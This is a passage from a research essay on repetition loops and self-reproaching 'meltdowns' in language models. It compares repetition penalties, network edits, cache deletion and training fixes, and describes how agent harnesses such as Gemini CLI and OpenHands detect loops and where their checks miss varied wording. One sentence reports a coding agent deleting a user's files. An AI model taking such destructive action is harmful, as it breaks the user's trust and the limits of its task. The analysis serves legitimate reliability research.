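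Some services offer a partial fix. AI21's *Repetition penalties* describes settings that switch the penalty off for common function words, punctuation, numbers, spaces and emojis. This would protect "I" and "am", but if emojis were exempt, the penalty would not stop Gemma from writing 32 crying faces in a row.

Code is a bigger problem because a program has to repeat its brackets, keywords and variable names. If "for i in range(" is five tokens, blocking repeated 5-grams allows it only once per program. When the rule also counts the prompt, as it does by default in Hugging Face's library, an agent can't quote a line of the user's code to change it.

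Lazaridis and colleagues measured this kind of damage by asking Gemma 4 E4B, the second-smallest of the four Gemma 4 models, for a long Rust program 30 times at each setting. All the results were acceptable with no penalty and with a θ of 1.15. At 1.30, 22 runs reached the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained corrupted code. In one, the model replaced the standard command "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist. The same setting turned a polite refusal into "I cannot help with thus". The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 wrote clean code at all three settings, so a value that is safe for one model may be harmful for another.

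The penalty that Ginart and colleagues propose is more selective. It borrows from file compression, where software replaces a passage that has occurred before with a short reference to the earlier copy. A reference to a match of L tokens, D tokens back, costs log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits. A token with no match costs log₂ |A| + 1 bits, where |A| is the size of the vocabulary, or 17.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The rule changes the scores as follows:

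z_i → z_i + α · Δ_i

Δ_i is the number of bits that token i would add to the compressed text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A token that extends a long match adds almost nothing, so it becomes less likely relative to tokens that break the pattern. Ginart and colleagues report that this penalty let open reasoning models use greedy decoding without degenerate repetition or loss of ability, while the usual penalties left repetition rates of up to 4 percent or more. It would probably have ended the 86 lines with less damage to the code. But a new insult also breaks the match, so the penalty doesn't discourage the model from insulting itself in new words.

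### Tight loops, soft loops and endless correction

Lazaridis and colleagues came closest to testing the fourth premise when they asked Gemma 4 for factual lists. They distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *tight loop*, a block of 5 to 40 tokens repeats verbatim at least three times at the end of the output. In a *soft loop*, at least four consecutive lines are identical apart from their list numbers, as when the smallest model answered "Volans" for 41 constellations.

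They tried to remove these loops by editing the network directly. First they disabled one layer at a time to see which layers affected the probability of the looping token. Then they ranked the neurons in those layers by their estimated contribution to that token, and tested edits to the top-ranked neurons on complete responses. The edit usually set a neuron's output to zero. In the smallest model, reversing one neuron's output worked better, because other neurons could sustain the loop even with the top three set to zero. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, they disabled three subnetworks.

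On new prompts and random seeds, the edits cut detected loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. Most of the improvement came from E4B, which went from 18 loops to 2 in 96 responses, and the 31-billion-parameter model, which went from 13 to 3. In the 26-billion-parameter model, the edits had no clearer effect than disabling random subnetworks. In the smallest model, the selected edit reduced loops but also shortened some lists, lowering the share of correct items from 80 to 70 percent.

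The two larger models had more trouble when Lazaridis and colleagues let them write up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table covers three difficult lists, with 48 responses per row.

| Model | Repetition penalty (θ) | Looped until the limit | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | None | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | None | 10 | 29 | 9 |
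| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, original | None | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, original | 1.15 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | None | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

In the original 31B model, the penalty halved the loops, but endless self-correction nearly tripled and only two more responses finished. The model more often kept rewording its doubts instead of repeating a phrase. This is what one would expect if looping was only one way the model could get stuck.

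The 26B model's results are more favorable to the fourth premise. With the penalty, the model looped and corrected itself less often, and twice as many of its responses finished. The edited version of the model looped more with the penalty than without it, yet many more of its responses finished. A loop count therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will complete its answer, and a finished list may still be wrong.

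The edits without a penalty did worse than no edit by that measure, since fewer responses finished in both models. In the 31B model, this seems to be partly because the edit disrupted a useful check. When listing constellations, the unedited model often went through the alphabet to the end, noting that no names began with W, X, Y or Z, and then gave its answer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it produced a complete list in five of eight runs, compared with one of eight after the edit. The check is itself repetitive, so it is hard to remove loops without also removing some of the model's ability to verify its work.

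### Clearing a loop from the cache

LoopGuard, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, leaves the network and the scores alone and deletes the repetition from the server's KV cache. It monitors the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20 percent of the tokens are different from one another.
- The text compresses to less than 12 percent of its size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for several tokens in a row.

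If at least two of these are present and further checks show that the repetition is persisting, LoopGuard removes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text. The model then continues without most of the repetition in its cache.

On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters looped in 93.5 to 100 percent of runs without LoopGuard and in 1.3 to 2.7 percent with it. Average output length fell from nearly the 2,500-token limit to about 1,400 tokens. LoopGuard did not lower the score on a set of questions about long documents, which was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache.

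LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per response on average, which suggests that the models often started looping again after the first deletion. The remaining context could still lead them back into a loop. In the compiler session, deleting the 86 lines would have left Gemini with a record of failed repairs and some of its earlier comments on them. Thinning older text could also make a coding session worse, since agents repeat tool calls more when the record of those calls is missing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats an idea in different words.

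### Training a model to repeat itself less

Training against repetition goes back at least to 2019, when Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

L = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

The first term rewards the model for giving the correct next token x_t a high probability. The sum penalizes any probability the model gives to repeating earlier tokens c from the same text, other than x_t. With α = 1, an unwanted token adds 0.69 to the loss at a probability of 0.5 and 6.2 at 0.998.

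They also trained the model on its own output, applying the second term to tokens in repeated sequences. In a model trained on Wikipedia articles, the two methods together reduced the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding from 44.2 to 5.8 percent, compared with 0.6 percent in human text, but made the model slightly worse at predicting real text. The first method alone lowered the share only to 28.3 percent. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises it for sometimes making irrelevant tokens more likely. DITTO, the later method that trained on pasted repetitions, had a similar aim.

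One example in Welleck and colleagues' paper is surprisingly close to a meltdown. Given the start of a passage about a damaged aircraft, the ordinary model wrote "We're going to crash" over and over. The retrained model had a character promise to get back to the water, then continued the story. The same training also removed a loop of the word "Portuguese". If meltdowns are purely degeneration, a cure should work this way, regardless of the text's tone. But the model was continuing somebody else's story and had not failed at a task of its own.

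Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, published a more targeted method called Antidoom in July 2026. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes how it works:

1. Generate responses at a low temperature to prompts that tend to cause loops.
2. Find passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters.
3. Locate the first token of the first repeat and collect up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own ranking.
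4. Train the model to prefer those alternatives at that one position, while holding its other scores close to their original values.

The tokens that most often began a loop in one of Liquid AI's models included "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Under greedy decoding, the company's training cut the looping rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9 to 1 percent. The rate for an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent, and that model's test scores rose. Liquid AI attributes the whole gain to the reduction in loops, since the training taught the model no mathematics or programming. After training, both models did best at low temperatures, so higher temperatures had apparently helped before mainly by avoiding loops.

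The method is easy to overdo, because longer training tended to degrade the models and create new loops. Even a good first round could expose other tokens that start loops, which then needed a second round. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the same method and tested it on 400 new prompts, 181 of which had led to loops in the original model. None did after training, but only 68 of those 181 responses finished, and the other 113 still ran into the token limit. When they ran the training for its full length, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 88 to 15 percent. On Gemma 4 E4B, where they could collect only about a tenth as many training examples, the method made no difference, with 18 loops in 96 responses both before and after.

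If Antidoom were applied to the end of the Gemini log, it would target the "I" that begins the second identical sentence. The model would learn to replace it with another word that was already likely there. After a page of self-reproach, those words could include "You" and "My", either of which could begin another apology.

### Loop, self-reproach and task

The first part of the fourth premise is well supported. Given the results from LoopGuard and Antidoom, Google could probably have prevented the 86 identical lines, even though ordinary repetition penalties are unreliable.

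The evidence that these remedies would end the self-reproach is much weaker. They all respond to repeated tokens, and most of Gemini's bleak comments before the list were not repeats. Gemma's frustration did depend heavily on its own earlier replies, and a penalty covering the whole conversation might weaken that dependence by keeping the model from reusing its gloomy vocabulary. But the penalty would also steer the model towards words it hasn't used yet, and after "fool" and "failure" those may be harsher. The only intervention known to make such episodes rare in Gemma was preference training that paired frustrated answers with calm ones.

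Ending a loop seems to get a task going again only if the model could have done the task anyway. Antidoom raised test scores because some loops were interrupting work the models could have finished. But when Chen and colleagues blocked an agent's repeated tool calls, its success rate hardly changed. Gemini was still naming specific bugs during its breakdown, so it might have carried on with the compiler if something had ended the loop, but it might also have kept failing and apologizing.

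### A test on Gemma

None of these studies tested its remedy on a model that was criticizing itself over a failed task, and there seems to be no published test of a repetition penalty on a meltdown. Gemma 3 27B would be a good model to test, because repeated rejection reliably produces distress in it and anyone can change how its software picks tokens.

Researchers would first need tasks that can be solved, unlike the impossible puzzles in the earlier experiments, so that a model could recover and resume work. They could use programming bugs that Gemma sometimes fixes when it starts afresh, and begin each session with several failed repairs. They would then run the same sessions with no penalty, with a θ of 1.15, with a frequency penalty of 0.5, and with 5-gram blocking. They would also run them on Gemma after the preference training, with no penalty, to see what a treatment aimed at tone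 can do.

If a weak penalty fails to stop a meltdown, a defender of the account can fairly reply that it didn't suppress repetition. So researchers should first find settings that nearly eliminate neutral loops in the same model, such as those in long factual lists, without corrupting its code. If ordinary penalties have no such setting, researchers could use LoopGuard or the compression-based penalty. They should also have the penalty count repetition across the whole conversation in some runs and only within the current reply in others.

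Looping, self-reproach and task performance need separate measures. A program can count identical 30-grams. A rater can score the self-reproach, but only after software has removed duplicate sentences, because repeated despair scores higher on the scale used for Gemma. Otherwise, a penalty that only shortened the loops would appear to calm the model. To measure task performance, researchers could count how often Gemma tries a new repair after its first reproachful comment, and how often the tests then pass.

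Researchers could also test whether the timing of the penalty matters. In one set of runs, the penalty would be on from the start, as the fourth premise requires. In another, they would save the session at the first repeated sentence and continue it 50 times with the penalty and 50 times without. If the penalty works only in the first set, it probably prevents the build-up of self-reproach. If it ends the loop in the second set but the next sentences are new insults, something other than repetition kept the self-reproach going.

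If about 70 percent of the programming sessions reach high frustration, as in Gemma's longest puzzle conversations, about 100 runs per setting would usually be enough to detect a fall to 50 percent. The pure-degeneration account predicts a much larger fall, to roughly the rate at which neutral loops persist under the same penalty.

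## Loop detection in agent software

A repetition penalty acts on single tokens, often only within one reply. A harness has much more information, because it runs every tool call, receives every result and stores the whole session. It can detect that an agent has run the same failing command in five separate requests, which a penalty on the current reply would miss. It can also stop the run or bring in another model, which a penalty can't do.

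### The rules in Gemini CLI and OpenHands

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, uses three checks to detect loops. The simplest counts consecutive tool calls with the same name and arguments. The limit is five, according to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent program that copies the approach. *fix(core): hard-stop repeated identical tool calls* (he-yufeng, 2026) describes the same limit in Qwen Code, an agent whose detector has the same design.

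The second check looks for repeated text. According to the code's comments (Google, 2025), the program examines the output in fixed-length chunks and records where each chunk occurs. It reports a loop if the same chunk occurs a set number of times and the occurrences are, on average, no more than five chunk lengths apart. It skips blocks of code, where repetition is normal. "I am a disgrace." is 17 characters long with the space after it, so identical chunks would have been 17 characters apart. This check would probably have caught the 86 lines early, but it would be much less likely to catch Gemini's earlier comments, which kept changing.

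In the third check, a language model reads the recent history and judges whether the agent is making progress. It first runs after 40 turns, then normally every 10. *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) raised these numbers from 30 and 3 because the checker had wrongly flagged edits to many files as loops. The checker now also receives the user's original request. Of the three checks, only this one could plausibly recognise 20-odd failed repairs as a loop if each repair was different.

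aishaneeshah, in *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, added a response in two steps. At the first detection, the program cuts off the reply and sends the model a message asking it to "take a step back" and rethink its approach. A second detection ends the run, even if the new loop is of a different type.

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector that is on by default and can halt a run. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists these patterns:

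- The same action produces the same result at least four times.
- The same action produces an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two different pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles.
- The agent repeatedly runs into errors about its context window.

OpenHands decides whether two actions are the same by comparing the tool, the content of the action and the "thought" (the text the model wrote along with it). Taken literally, this rule means that varied self-reproach could prevent an action loop from being detected. If an agent ran the same failing test three times and called itself a fool, then a failure, then a disgrace, the three actions would count as different. The rule about consecutive messages would detect despair in any wording, but only if it came as several messages, and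 the 86 lines may have been a single reply.

### Handing over at the third repeat

*Stop Going in Circles*, from November 2026, tests a detector that switches the agent to another model when it detects a loop. The agent normally runs on Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list and writes no reasoning. Jev's loops therefore can't involve self-reproach, though its input includes a history of its actions.

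At each step, the program describes the situation by a key k, made from fields such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It leaves out the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. If N(k, a) is the number of times the agent has already taken action a in situation k, the program intervenes when

N(k, a) ≥ 2

It intercepts the third attempt. A large language model then takes up to two actions before Jev resumes control. One household task was to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The large model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, Jev had reached the 100-step limit.

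The table shows how often Jev repeated itself when it worked alone, and how the success rate changed with two kinds of intervention. "Repeats blocked" means the program replaced a repeated action with Jev's next choice. The last column is an average over seven large models.

| Task | Runs with repetition | Of these, successful | Success, Jev alone | Success, repeats blocked | Success, with handover |
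|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (134) | 44 | 14 | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Finding objects with a map (100) | 64 | 3 | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% |
| Cooking game (100) | 51 | 7 | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% |

In total, 24 of the 159 runs with repetition still succeeded, so a detector that halted every such run would have stopped some that were going to succeed. In the map task, however, repetition came close to separating failed runs from successful ones, since all 36 runs without it succeeded.

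Blocking repeats helped more here than it did for the agents that Chen and colleagues and Gumaan tested, perhaps because Jev always had a list of other actions to choose from. But repetition was only part of the problem, and the agent mostly needed a better next step. In the map task, blocking cut the number of repeated steps from 5,462 to 42 and solved 62 percent of the tasks. Handing over to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 282 repeated steps but solved 97 percent of the tasks.

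The timing of the help mattered too. In a comparison where another large model, GLM-5.3, took about the same number of actions at random moments, it solved 74 percent of the map tasks, compared with 99 percent when repetition triggered the handover. (The random version also returned control after one action, so timing may not explain the whole difference.)

A detector like this can't help if the damage comes before the repetition. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 cooking games when it controlled every step, but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 losses followed an irreversible mistake by Jev, such as destroying an ingredient. The detector also wouldn't help if a coding agent deleted a user's files, as Gemini did in Duncan Haldane's session, before repeating anything.

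### What each response leaves in the context

Switching models is one of several common responses to a loop. These responses differ in whether they remove the text that drives self-reinforcement and whether they keep a record of what the model has tried.

| Response | The repeated text or calls | The record of what failed |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the run | No longer matter unless the session resumes | Stays in the saved log, if there is one |
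| Warn the model | Stay in the context | Stays, and the warning adds to it |
| Delete the loop | Disappear | May disappear too |
| Restart with a summary | Mostly disappear | Depends on the summary |
| Switch models | Stay, but a different model reads them | Stays |

Halting is the only certain way to end a loop, and it often sacrifices little useful work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that most failed runs by coding agents continue long after success has become impossible. Runs in which the agent repeatedly fixed the wrong problem made up 24 percent of failures but 39 percent of the wasted work. Halting also allows a restart. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes loops of tool calls that lasted up to 37 hours, although the same prompt finished within seconds when the user reran it a few minutes later.

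A warning leaves the repeated text in the context for the model to copy, so it has to influence the model more than the repetition does. This can work in easy cases. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for genetic data, reports that a reminder stopped 12 of 14 loops. But that agent tended to repeat a call because it failed to detect that it had finished, and the reminder only had to make it write a summary. In Gumaan's experiments with failed calls, an instruction not to repeat them had little effect.

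Where the warning appears can matter more than how forcefully it is worded. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models on tool errors, including errors that no retry could fix. In one test, they deleted the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message telling the model to stop and inform the user. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 2 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent with no intervention. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model always stopped. With a smaller Llama model, even adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note in the earlier message never worked in 60 attempts. The other models showed almost no average difference between the two methods. These results support Gemini CLI's practice of sending its warning as a new message.

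Deleting a failed call from the context removes the text that the model would copy. Gumaan found that greedy decoding reproduced a failed call exactly in 19 percent of cases when the call was in the context, and in none when given only the context from before the attempt. But deletion can restore the context that led to the call, as it did when Gumaan's harness erased failures. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, and that adding the failed call itself is not the right change. Adding a short description of the error meets both conditions.

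Some products delete more than that. A reviewer of he-yufeng's change to Qwen Code found that after the program stops a loop, it doesn't save the interrupted turn in the history. The user can continue the session normally, but the model has no record of that turn.

Some evidence suggests that a useful record helps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had already recovered from one error. They recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. But this may only mean that some types of error are easier to recover from. Errors left in the context can also harm a model's performance, and Cheng and colleagues found that removing them only partly restored it.

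Summarising older history removes most of the repeated wording, but Chen and colleagues found that agents looped more after their harness had done this. OpenClaw, another agent program, has a safeguard for this case. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the program checks the next three tool calls after shortening an overfull context. If all three have the same arguments and the same result, it ends the run with an error message that the loop persisted.

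Switching models keeps the repeated text but changes how likely the model is to continue it. *Doom loop detection*, a guide to the loop detector from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, describes a setting that uses a stronger model for one turn and then switches back. The new model can still continue the loop, though. In the mathematics experiments, the stronger teacher model also looped under greedy decoding when it had to continue from a late point in its student's loop.

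### Responses to self-reproach

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these responses on a model that was reproaching itself. The studies above measured repeated calls, errors and completed tasks, but not the tone of the text.

The closest evidence on deletion comes from the experiments on Gemma, where frustration was much rarer when a note replaced the model's earlier replies. But those replies were replaced from the start of the conversation, whereas a detector acts only after the spiral has begun. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied repairs made after a problem had begun, but the problem was a different one, the lingering influence of earlier pressure on the model to accept something false. Deleting or cutting off the history restored normal answers in all 14 cases, and replacing it with a neutral summary did so in 11. Extra instructions often failed while the history remained.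 If self-reproach responds similarly, deleting the history should reduce it more reliably than adding a warning.

A warning might even make the tone worse. Gemma became more frustrated when a user kept telling it that it was wrong, and a loop warning is also negative feedback. The warning could stop a repeated tool call but prompt another apology. But Gemma's frustration almost vanished when the user changed the subject, so a warning that gave the model a specific new task might help. A summary could also help or hurt, because a harness that lets the model summarise its own failures may carry "I have failed you" into the new context.

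Researchers could compare the five responses by saving a Gemma session when a detector fires and continuing it many times with each response. They could again score self-reproach and task progress separately.

### False alarms

Some useful work looks like a loop. An agent waiting for a long job to finish may check the job's status ten times and get "still running" each time. Under the OpenHands rules, this would count as a loop at the fourth identical answer if the agent wrote the same text with each request. OpenClaw's loop detection, which is off unless the user enables it, has a separate rule for such polling. By default, that rule warns after 10 repeats and blocks after 20.

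Comparing results as well as calls prevents some false alarms. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares only the calls. If the same call occurs three times among the last 20, the harness warns the model and skips the call. If the call comes up again, the harness pauses for the user. An agent that reruns the same test after every repair would trigger this rule even if each repair fixed something. But a command that reports how long it took may never produce the same output twice, so OpenClaw ignores details such as duration and process number when comparing results.

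Users have reported false positives from loop detectors. LyalinDotCom reports in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that Gemini CLI mistook a single slow search for a loop. *How to disable loop detection?* reports that Cursor stopped an agent that was testing a game by pressing keys and taking screenshots, and that there was no way to turn the detector off.

Repeating a call is sometimes the right response. When a tool failed temporarily in Woo and colleagues' first study, five of six models retried the call in at most 37 percent of cases, although a retry would have worked. A general warning against repetition could make such models retry even less often.

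A language model can judge progress without rigid counting, but its judgement may be poor. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the best model they tested correctly identified the cause of an agent's failure only 18.15 percent of the time when it worked from the raw record. A progress check may well do better, because deciding whether an agent is stuck should be easier than explaining why it failed.

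### Spirals that nobody counts

Detectors also make it harder to find out how common meltdown spirals are. Gemini CLI's first warning doesn't produce the event that signals a loop to other parts of the program. In an invented example, 100 runs contain self-reproach, 40 of them turn into identical lines, and the warning ends 30 of those loops. Anyone counting loop events would find 10. Google may record the warnings elsewhere, but it hasn't published any counts.

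Users can mistake a halt triggered by loop detection for a different fault. In the Cursor thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, a user attributes repeated interruptions of Gemini sessions to the connection, but the error message was "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected". According to the reply, the detector sometimes fires by mistake during long tasks, so the number of these errors wouldn't be a reliable count of loops.

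The missing cases are also a biased sample. OpenRouter warns that its detector doesn't catch the same idea in different words, and most of the text checks described here miss it too. They cut off identical lines like those that made the 2025 transcript famous, but they don't stop or count the varied self-reproach that came before them. If public reports of meltdowns become rarer, models may be melting down less often, or harnesses may just be stopping the output before it fills a page. To tell the difference, companies would have to save the text that precedes each intervention, along with text from runs where no detector fired, and rate all of it for self-reproach.
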